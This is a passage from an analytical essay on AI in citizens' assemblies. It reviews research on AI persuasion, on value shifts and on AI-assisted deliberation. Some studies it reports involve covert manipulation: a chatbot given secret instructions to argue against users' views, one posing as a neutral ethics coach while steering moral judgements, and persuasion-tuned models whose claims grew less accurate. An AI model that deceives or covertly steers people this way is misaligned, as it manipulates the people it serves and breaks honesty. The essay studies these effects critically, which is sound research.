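| Discussion | Combining the results of many groups | More people can take part | Members cannot see how it was done |
| Decision | Drafting consensus statements | Saves time | AI begins to act as a participant |
| Follow-up | Adapting reports for different audiences | More of the public hears about the result | Bias and invented facts |

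McKinney would address most of these concerns by combining AI with people. Staff would check what a model produces, members could correct it, and human facilitators would still lead at least some groups. AI can greatly increase the scale of deliberation. Stanford's automated facilitator has served 2,069 small groups in a single project, which would otherwise have needed more than 500 moderators working in 19 languages.

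Some of the concerns should fade as models get better at translating more languages and invent fewer facts. Other concerns would remain even with a perfect model. When facilitators combine the results of several groups on a whiteboard, members can watch and object, and a model's accuracy does not replace that opportunity.

### AI for learning, people for deciding

The organisers of the invented assembly on legal rights for AI could let the 100 members question a language model during the first two weekends, then have them discuss, draft and vote without AI during the last two. This arrangement would fit Anna Mowbray's suggestion, on a University of Bath blog, that a model could stand in for an expert.

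Excluding AI only from an assembly's discussion protects the stage in which members owe one another reasons. But members would lose a model's help during that stage, when it might alert them to a strong objection they had passed over.

A ban on AI that begins after the learning stage may leave members unprotected when they are easiest to influence. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research on citizens' juries in which attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected on their own than during the formal discussion. If that is typical, many members would have settled their views before the ban began. Answering questions on demand, which McKinney considers an especially risky use of AI, also belongs to the learning stage.

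The stages also overlap. Enríquez and colleagues divide online deliberation into gathering people's input, reflection, exchange of arguments and synthesis, but note that real projects commonly merge, reorder or repeat these stages. The same happens in assemblies. If a member asks on the third weekend whether any country already gives legal rights to a river, the group has returned to the learning stage, and the organisers must either restore access to the chatbot or find someone who can answer.

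Organisers can make AI safer to learn from. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) describes four workshops held in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024, each with between 12 and about 30 participants. A chatbot served as the expert, drawing on 30 disclosed sources that participants could select or leave out. Participants could question it only as a group. They had to agree on one question, which a facilitator typed in, and everyone saw the answer on a shared screen.

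This deliberately slowed people down. While settling the wording, they ended up discussing what they really wanted to know. They also criticised the chatbot's flat, official-sounding answers for leaving things out. Participants in Kraków distrusted government sources, while those in Madrid were wary of the news media, so even choosing sources started a useful argument.

The workshops lasted between two and a half and five hours and were not citizens' assemblies. They used AI during the discussion as well as before it. The findings rest on field notes and conversations with facilitators, with no comparison group. Still, a rule of one shared question would suit the learning stage of an assembly, because it would prevent members from arriving at the discussion with different facts. The rule would disadvantage members who read with difficulty and want a chatbot to explain the briefing to them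 in private.

### A first view before any advice

Under another arrangement, members would form a view without AI and write it down before consulting a model. On the third Saturday, for example, each member might write a page on whether a being must be able to suffer before the law owes it anything, then question a chatbot for an hour and revise the page. The assembly would keep both versions.

Nobody seems to have proposed this for assemblies, but researchers who study advice often use the same sequence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction about a person from a profile, saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. The difference between their two predictions shows how much they relied on the AI.

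The order matters partly because AI can make people feel that they ought to have an answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. Paying people for correct answers raised the second figure only to 7 percent, but made them more willing to overrule the advice. On a new moral question, "I don't know" may be a member's most honest answer on the first day, and a blank or hesitant first page would record that uncertainty.

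People can still be swayed by advice after writing down their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI system's, and on average their final estimates lay about halfway between the two. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure. Averaging can be sensible when two sources estimate the same quantity, but it makes less sense for a question such as whether suffering is necessary for rights, where the middle position may be indefensible.

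This arrangement mainly preserves evidence of what AI changed. In an experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, data specialists who followed an AI agent's suggestions seldom mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Two dated pages, one written before using AI and one after, would be more reliable than memory. If 40 of an assembly's 100 members moved towards the same answer after an hour with a chatbot, the assembly could ask them why before it voted. The record would show only that their answers had changed, and they might have had good reasons for changing them.

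Writing down a position takes time, and people who have done so may feel bound to defend it and become less open to other views, much as Madison feared delegates would if they had to speak in public. Organisers could reduce that pressure by keeping the pages anonymous and publishing only the totals.

### Questions but no arguments

The assembly could also let AI ask questions but forbid it to supply facts or arguments, which is the rule for an AI reflector. Li and colleagues tested this in an experiment where a chatbot spent seven minutes asking each participant about a policy, including what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. If a participant asked for a fact, the chatbot told them to look it up. Each participant then joined two other people for a discussion without the chatbot, and these discussions scored higher on quality than those held without a chatbot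 conversation beforehand.

DemocracyNext reports that assemblies in Japan have used a similar tool called Cartographer. After an expert has spoken and taken questions, each member uses it alone to set out what they think and what they do not yet understand. The members at the table then look at everyone's responses together on a large screen. This brings quiet members' views into the conversation before the most confident person has spoken, which might reduce the influence of whoever speaks first.

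If AI were allowed only to ask questions, the arguments would still come from people. A retired nurse in the hypothetical assembly who concludes that the capacity to suffer is essential would have found her own reasons and could defend them. But the assembly would give up much of what AI does best, such as explaining the difference between two kinds of legal right or putting the case for a religious minority that the lottery had missed.

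The rule is also difficult to define. "What would change your mind?" leaves a member free to answer in any direction, but "Companies feel nothing and have rights, so why should an AI system have to suffer first?" is an argument phrased as a question. One practitioner McKinney interviewed suggested that an AI devil's advocate should phrase its objections as open-ended questions, to avoid pushing people in a particular direction. This phrasing would soften an objection, but the choice of objections would still favour some views over others.

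Summaries cause a similar problem. Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, warns that the order of questions and the wording of summaries will shape people's thinking even if nobody intends it. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that pleasant software composes a coherent view and presents it to people as their own. An assembly could publish the questions in advance and have members write their own summaries. But a fixed list of questions cannot respond to what someone has just said, and the organisers would hardly need AI to ask them.

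### Two panels, one without AI

In a fourth arrangement, the organisers would divide the 100 members by lot into two panels of 50, which would hear the same speakers and have the same number of days. One panel could use AI for anything except voting, and the other would do without it, assuming its members kept to the rule. The organisers would then compare the results.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for parallel assemblies of this kind or held them. The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest, since it randomly assigned people to groups that reflected with a chatbot, answered similar questions in writing without it, or watched an unrelated video. Without the writing group, researchers could not have told whether any improvement in the discussions came from AI or just from seven minutes of reflection. For the same reason, parallel assemblies might need a third panel with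 human research assistants instead of AI.

Comparing panels could show which arguments came up only where members used AI, and whether those members' views became more alike. It could also put DemocracyNext's test into practice. After the last session, the organisers could ask both panels to discuss a new question without AI. If the panel that had used AI reasoned less well than the other, that would be direct evidence that its members had lost a skill, or at least had not developed it.

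Chance would make the votes hard to interpret. If the public were evenly divided, two random panels of 50 would differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time, even if their members never spoke to one another. The gap could widen if members influenced one another, as it did between the separate "worlds" of Macy and colleagues. Li and colleagues compared 391 groups of three people. A government could not hold that many assemblies, but it might manage ten small panels on an important enough question.

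Even a difference too large to be due to chance would not show which panel was right. Suppose 80 percent of the members who used AI want legal protection for systems that might be able to suffer, against 45 percent of the others. The model may have raised a serious consideration that the other panel missed, or it may have made a weak argument sound strong. The result fits both explanations, and there is no independent measure of the right answer to decide between them. The AI-free panel is not a neutral standard, because tiredness, a charming speaker or the order of the agenda could have swayed it. Agreement between the panels would be just as ambiguous, since members of both might have shared an error before they began deliberating.

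If one panel relied on a factual error, however, such as a false claim about what current systems can do, the organisers could correct it and ask the members to vote again. Each panel could also read the other's reasons and reply to them. Any remaining disagreement would probably be about values, and the public would at least know that the answer depended on how people had deliberated.

The arrangement has drawbacks besides the extra staff it requires. Smaller panels are more likely to miss rare opinions. A panel of 50 has a 61 percent chance of missing a view held by one person in 100, compared with 37 percent for the whole assembly. If the panels disagreed, a government could also adopt whichever result it preferred, unless it had committed to a rule beforehand. It could commit to acting only on recommendations that both panels passed, but that would favour leaving the law as it is. Alternatively,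 it could commit to making only a provisional decision when the panels disagreed.

### Decisions that expire

A clause that makes a law lapse unless people renew it would limit the damage from a corrupted deliberation, whichever of these arrangements the assembly used. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, William MacAskill recommends such clauses for all major new laws and institutions. He fears that very advanced AI could enforce commitments indefinitely. He thinks temporary decisions are especially suitable for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems. The term might last 20 years, or until computers had done a set amount of work, since AI might pack decades of change into a much shorter time.

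MacAskill cites the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of September 1789, in which Jefferson wrote that no society can make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to a limit of 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right". The same calculation would give a longer limit today, because people live longer.

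Jefferson also considered the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation make repeal difficult. An expiry date requires the law's supporters to win again to keep it. If AI helped to mislead the first assembly and the law had no expiry date, those who benefited from the mistake would only need to block repeal.

Madison replied in February 1790 (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*) that the idea would work badly in practice. A government that people revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would encourage new factions, and if the renewal went wrong, the country might have no government at all. Property would lose value as the date approached, because nobody could be sure of keeping it. He thought it better to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they say otherwise.

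The satellite organisation Intelsat avoided the worst of these dangers. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States and its partners founded it in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes. In return for quick and favourable terms, the United States had to agree to renegotiate later. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and ended an American company's management of the system. The interim terms had set a date for new talks but no date for the organisation to end, so its satellites kept working while the members negotiated.

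For the invented assembly, a similar clause might keep a law on AI rights in force while requiring a new assembly after, say, five years. That would address Madison's worry about a gap, but it would weaken Jefferson's safeguard, because opponents of change could prolong the talks. The Intelsat talks took four years, and they succeeded among allies who wanted the system to continue and whose strongest member had accepted from the start that it would lose some control.

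A renewal clause cannot reverse everything done under a law. If the law let AI systems own property, they might control a large part of the economy by the time it came up for review. If it denied them protection and they could in fact suffer, a better law five years later would not undo the suffering. The second assembly might also rely on the same models as the first, or on more persuasive ones, and repeat the first assembly's error. It would have a better chance of noticing the error if the first assembly had recorded what its members thought before they consulted AI.

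## How strongly AI changes people's views

Written first views and expiry dates are useful only if AI changes the views of the people who use it. Most researchers who have measured this told a model to argue for a position, then compared a person's opinion before and after the conversation. By this measure, current models are more persuasive than even champion debaters. There is much less evidence about models that haven't been told to persuade, or about effects on people's values rather than their policy opinions.

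### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the toughest test so far of AI against human persuaders, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for it. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

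In every group of human persuaders except the first, the best performer won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues that every group argued about. The table shows each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Rise in agreement | AI's lead |
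|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, including practice against the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

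Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

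An assembly could therefore weaken AI's influence by slowing it down rather than banning it. The workshops where the whole group had to agree on one question for a shared screen did roughly this, though for other reasons. But a slowed model would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and few organisers would want every member to have such a debater beside them arguing for the same side.

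In the fourth experiment, participants talked to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When researchers followed up with participants, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. This is reassuring about people's long-term opinions, but less so about assemblies, because they make their recommendations on a particular day, and a resulting law can last for decades after the influence has faded.

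### Many facts, some of them false

A larger study, published in *Science* in December 2025, had already shown the importance of factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues, and compared ways of making the models more persuasive.

Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and instructing the model to use facts and evidence increased it by 27 percent. Other methods that people often worry about did less. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on a 100-point scale, and using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. A small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models,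 when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least a dozen of its possible replies at each turn. Checking the official supplier would therefore not fully protect an assembly, because a lobby group with a modest budget could offer members a persuasive chatbot of its own.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. With the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model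 making many claims may use up the reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

It is hard to say whether this is manipulation. A person who changes their mind after hearing 30 true and relevant facts has no reason to complain. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, and a model that relied on this would be exploiting a mental shortcut. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which of these was happening, but they found that participants were poor at noticing errors. Participants were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when few of its claims were false as when many were, and false claims left them feeling just as well informed as true ones.

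Fact-checkers could deal with part of this problem. If an assembly let AI argue about legal rights for AI systems, staff could check its claims overnight and read out corrections the next morning. They would have trouble checking every claim if 100 members each heard 37 in a quarter of an hour, which is another reason to slow the model down.

In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the same holds for an assembly that meets over four weekends, a persuasive conversation on the first Saturday would still have some influence on the final vote.

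### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

Persuaders want to change what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to talk with a model about one of several real petitions, on topics such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants who wanted to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. In the second of two experiments, a few minutes of conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

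The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment, though with so few conditions, these figures are too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The difference in who responded is stronger evidence. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did.

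Inside an assembly this difference may matter little, because every member votes anyway. It matters more in a constitutional moment, when signatures count as a sign of serious commitment. AI could produce many more signatures from real people who agree with a proposal, without leading any of them to think harder about it. Verifying that real people signed would not detect this. However, the actions in the study required little of participants, and a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot, which the researchers did by paying them.

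### When AI moves people the way deliberation does

The models in those experiments were all told to persuade people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied models that were only meant to discuss an issue, and compared the results with those of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens takes a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then takes the survey again.

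The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls that a Stanford laboratory held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, energy, voting systems and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six leading models, either about a group of these proposals or, in the control group, about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On average, support for a proposal tended to rise or fall as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so chatting with AI did not by itself explain the shifts.

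The researchers find this reassuring because they think people should judge AI's influence by comparing it with the influence of a fair process. People who disagree about taxes will not agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion about them, but they might agree on what makes a process fair. A deliberative poll gives people balanced information, time, and discussion with others who disagree with them, so the changes it produces probably come mostly from reasons that participants accept. If AI moves opinion in the same direction, that is some evidence that it works through similar reasons, while a shift in the opposite direction might mean something is wrong.

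The argument is sensible within limits, and the paper mostly stays within them. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, by Kroner Dale and colleagues, acknowledges that models could be moving people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, such as by using faulty arguments or giving only one side. The briefing materials and the models may also share a source. If experts and the texts that models learn from both overlook the same consideration, the poll and the chatbot will agree and both be wrong. For example, an assembly on slavery in 1700 might have reached the same wrong conclusion as a model trained on the writing of its day.

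Although the polls and the conversations with AI moved views in the same direction, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls and did not narrow after the AI conversations. This difference would matter to an assembly that needs a large majority to pass a recommendation, because it depends on people with opposing views moving closer together. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

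Past polls are also a poor guide to new questions. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and facts about AI change even faster. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore want a steady supply of new deliberative polls. But if participants prepare for those polls with chatbots, researchers will increasingly be comparing one kind of AI influence with another. Anyone who wants to use human deliberation to check AI has a reason to keep at least some of that deliberation free of AI, even if they think AI's influence is mostly good.

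### Values, as distinct from opinions

A person can change their opinion of a policy without changing what they value. Suppose a member of the invented assembly opposes legal rights for AI because she thinks only humans can hold them. An AI then tells her that companies hold some legal rights, and she drops her objection. The AI may have changed her vote, but only by correcting a factual belief, not by changing her values. Models persuade mainly by supplying factual claims, so much of the opinion change in the large studies could be of this kind. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues also had models recast arguments to fit the listener's moral values, and this worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

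Deeper commitments may also be harder to shift. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, conversations favouring an election candidate raised support for that candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, a much smaller effect than on policy opinions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found that chatbots arguing from political values could change attitudes. Its analysis of the conversations suggests that people with moderate views were easier to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

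The most direct attempt to change moral judgements is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an experiment with a chatbot that was supposedly a neutral ethics coach. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot tried to raise low ratings, whose average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to lower high ratings, whose average fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes lasted at least two weeks and, if anything, grew slightly. Participants found the steering chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about other things, which the researchers take as a sign that participants had not noticed the steering.

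Two weeks would be long enough to affect an assembly's vote. But the sample was small, and only 26 people gave ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise. The chatbot also pushed every rating towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a question twice. The researchers report further analyses that rule this out, but a larger experiment that pushed some high ratings higher would be more convincing. Also, someone who judges a manager less harshly for promoting a relative may just have thought of an excuse for the manager, without changing their view of fairness.

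*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closest to measuring unprompted influence on values. In the study, 200 Americans wrote advice on a series of real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each piece of advice, they completed a standard questionnaire about what matters to them in life. Before advising on the second dilemma, three-quarters of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to act as a thinking partner without arguing for any value or recommending a decision. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

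People who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who had read the summary. The difference was about a third to a half of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and was similar for all three models. It came mainly from higher ratings for values related to personal success, and people did not report caring much less about others. By the next dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

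This is evidence that a model can unintentionally shift people's priorities. It is weaker evidence that AI in particular caused the shift, because the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, and no participant discussed the dilemma with another person. A friend who asked about the job offer might have had the same effect. The shift was also brief. A typical session lasted under half an hour in total, so an assembly might avoid the problem by scheduling a lunch break between any conversation with AI and the vote. Still, participants' opinions of the model did not predict how much their priorities shifted, so asking members whether they trust the AI would not reveal who had been affected.

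### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Studies of single conversations reveal little about how using the same assistant every day affects people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, they gave some participants a version that followed secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

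The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to moving about one person in 100 and 21 in 100, respectively.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people using the biased version never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who had more conversations that mentioned it did not change their minds more. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, so they may have been too slight to persuade anyone. Users of the biased version were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and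 slightly less willing to recommend it.

A determined company might change views more by training the model to persuade, instead of just giving it instructions, or by giving it slanted sources. It could also push a broad outlook across many subjects, though the researchers point out that outsiders could detect this more easily. Many Americans have no firm view on basic income, so the result does not show what years of conversation might do to someone's values. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on values.

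The experiment suggests that some degrees of exclusion would be much more useful to an assembly than others. Isolating members from AI-shaped media while the assembly runs would remove an influence that appears to be small. Sustained conversation about the issue itself changed people's views, and a member has that kind of conversation when she asks a chatbot at home to explain the arguments about AI rights. If the evidence supports any exclusion, it supports keeping persuasive AI out of focused discussion of the assembly's question, both in the room and between weekend sessions. It gives little support to keeping members from using AI for unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday.

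### How much influence would justify exclusion

Even a large effect on people's views would not by itself justify excluding AI, because deliberation is supposed to change people's minds. If 72 of 100 assembly members support a recommendation that needs 75, any good speaker might decide the result by persuading three more, yet nobody concludes that assemblies should exclude good speakers. The case for excluding AI has to rest on something that human influence lacks, such as a shared slant that would push every assembly the same way, or on AI being more likely than people to change members' views for reasons they would reject if they understood them.

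An experiment could randomly assign groups to discuss a question of value before voting on a related policy, with help from an AI model that has no instructions to persuade, from a well-prepared human assistant, or from neither. Researchers would measure members' values and their opinions on the policy on the day of the vote and again a year later. After the vote, they would tell members which of the claims they had heard were false and what arguments the AI or the assistant had left out, and ask whether they wanted to change their answers. The case for excluding AI would be strong if the groups with AI changed their views much more than those with human help, if they all moved in the same direction, and if many members changed their answers back after learning what had been false or left out.

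The last part of the test is weak because members whose values AI had changed might approve of their new views as a result of that change, so their approval would prove little. Members who never used AI could judge whether the reasons were good, but other influences would have shaped their values too. The experiment could therefore detect influence that depends on errors and omissions more reliably than influence that changes a person's standards.

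Excluding AI should also have to work better than less restrictive measures. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection when they read it before talking to a model that tried to change their views. Organisers could combine a warning with overnight fact-checking, a pause before the vote and limits on the model's speed. If these measures removed most of the harmful influence, a ban would mainly deprive members of useful information.

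No study yet meets this standard for values, but the existing evidence justifies barring models instructed to argue for one side, since they are very persuasive and often inaccurate, and an assembly has little need for them. For models that only explain or ask questions, the known effects on values are small, brief or uncertain. This evidence may be good enough for an assembly whose recommendation will be reviewed in five years. It is less reassuring for an irreversible choice, because by the time researchers had measured a slow change in values, the people making the choice might already share it.

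## What deliberating groups gain and lose when AI takes part

AI could make a group's discussion better or worse without changing any member's values. Experiments that measure only individual opinions miss this. The most informative exception is the October 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, which scored the group discussions that people held after using an AI reflector.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

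The experiment involved 1,173 people in the United States. Each read a short factual briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public places. They then spent seven minutes talking with the chatbot, answering its guiding questions alone in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Participants who had prepared in the same way then discussed the policy by text in groups of three for ten minutes.

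Li and colleagues scored these 391 discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists designed for parliamentary debates. A message gets no points for reasoning if it only states a position, such as "I'm against it", and three points if it fully explains at least two reasons. It can get more points for replying to others, respecting the people a policy affects, taking counterarguments seriously and looking for common ground. One participant scored high by granting that facial recognition has advantages, then arguing that searches after a crime, backed by a warrant, would provide those advantages without constant surveillance.

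Groups that had used the AI reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had written alone. The effect is modest. About 62 percent of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50 percent expected if the reflector had made no difference. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the discussions, so the advantage did not come merely from spending seven minutes on the subject.

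The benefit appeared mainly in the 303 groups that included people on both sides, where the AI groups scored 0.38 higher than the video groups and 0.30 higher than the groups assigned writing alone. In the other 88 groups, the three conditions scored about the same. That makes sense, because imagining how an opponent reasons is most useful when there is an opponent in the group. But 88 groups are too few to rule out an effect as large as the one in divided groups.

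One exchange shows how the chatbot could help. A participant who supported the Medicaid rule believed that people who want government assistance should contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the rule would work in practice, the participant admitted to having only abstract arguments. The participant later remarked that health makes wealth possible, and the chatbot asked how that fitted with the principle about contributing. The participant then noticed that people need health to work, but under the rule they would need to work to keep their health care. In the group discussion, the same person said that the rule might unfairly hurt people too ill to work. Li and colleagues chose this exchange as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

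One advantage of writing alone was that more people admitted they lacked knowledge of the policy, about 42 percent compared with 22 percent of those who talked to the chatbot. This was probably because the written instructions included a question for everyone about what they did not know, while the chatbot raised the matter only when it seemed useful. People who wrote alone also rated their understanding of the policy lower, which may have been more accurate. This did not improve their discussions, and before the discussion they held slightly more extreme views than people who had watched the video. Still, an assembly that wants members to recognise the limits of their knowledge might do better to have them write alone, or might instruct the chatbot to ask everyone what they do not know.

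### When people changed their minds

The chatbot also affected when people changed their views. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote alone and 17 percent of those who watched the video. The average shifts on a seven-point scale were 0.42, 0.30 and 0.24 points. The video was unrelated to the policy, so the 0.24-point shift mostly reflects how much answers drift when people answer the same question twice.

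During the group discussion, the order reversed, with people who had watched the video moving by 0.70 points and people who had used the chatbot by 0.55. From start to finish, the average person in each condition moved by nearly the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points, and the overall direction did not differ. (The stages add up to more than the total because some people moved back.) Li and colleagues say that opinion change came after reflection in the AI condition and after discussion in the others, but this slightly oversimplifies the results, because even people who had used the chatbot moved more during discussion than during reflection.

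Supporters of AI can cite this as evidence that the chatbot did not steer anyone, since if it had favoured a side, its users should have ended up with different opinions from the other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot led people to rehearse the discussion in their heads, which the philosopher Robert Goodin calls "deliberation within", so they had already thought through some of the issues when the group met. During discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed most in the AI condition, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.37 in the video condition.

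Defenders of exclusion can cite the same figures. Some of the change in opinion that would have happened in discussion among citizens happened in private conversations with a chatbot instead. When a member changes her mind during a group discussion, the others have heard the argument that persuaded her and can challenge it, but if she changes it beforehand, they hear only her new view. If people who make binding decisions for one another should give the reasons themselves, this is a loss even when the final views are the same. The extra agreement may also be less welcome than it looks, since everyone had just talked to the same chatbot.

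The chatbot sometimes made mild arguments as well as asking questions. Its instructions allowed it to introduce one competing consideration when that seemed helpful. For instance, it told an opponent of facial recognition that a supporter might see quick identification of suspects as a necessary trade-off for public safety, and asked how such a supporter would reason about privacy.

The objection about private influence seems fair, but the problem seems fixable. An assembly could begin each discussion by asking members what, if anything, changed their minds while they used the chatbot. The others could then examine the reasons.

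### How much the scores can show

Li and colleagues used the same Google model, Gemma, as both the chatbot and the judge of the discussions. If participants picked up the chatbot's style, Gemma may have given them higher scores for writing the way it does. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. Human raters also scored 108 messages, and their totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, though there was almost no correlation on respect for the groups affected. This suggests that Gemma scores messages roughly as people do. But 108 messages, spread over three policies and three conditions, are too few to show whether human judges would have found the same advantage for the AI groups.

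The researchers did the work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in finding good uses for AI. They acknowledged several limits, including that everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, which would seldom happen outside an experiment. The participants were also anonymous and the session took about half an hour, whereas members of an assembly meet for days and get to know one another.

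The experiment also had no human questioner. Unlike the written instructions, the chatbot could respond to what someone had just said, so participants might have benefited as much from any attentive partner. A trained facilitator who asked each member the same questions might do as well or better. At seven minutes per member, an assembly of 100 would need nearly 12 hours from one facilitator, or 70 minutes each from ten. AI would therefore save money, but it may not offer the assembly anything that human facilitators couldn't.

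### A mediator that predicts a vote

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested in experiments published in 2024, takes a larger part in deliberation than the AI reflector. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* sets out how it works:

1. Up to five people each write a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
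2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the same way. The members rank those, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

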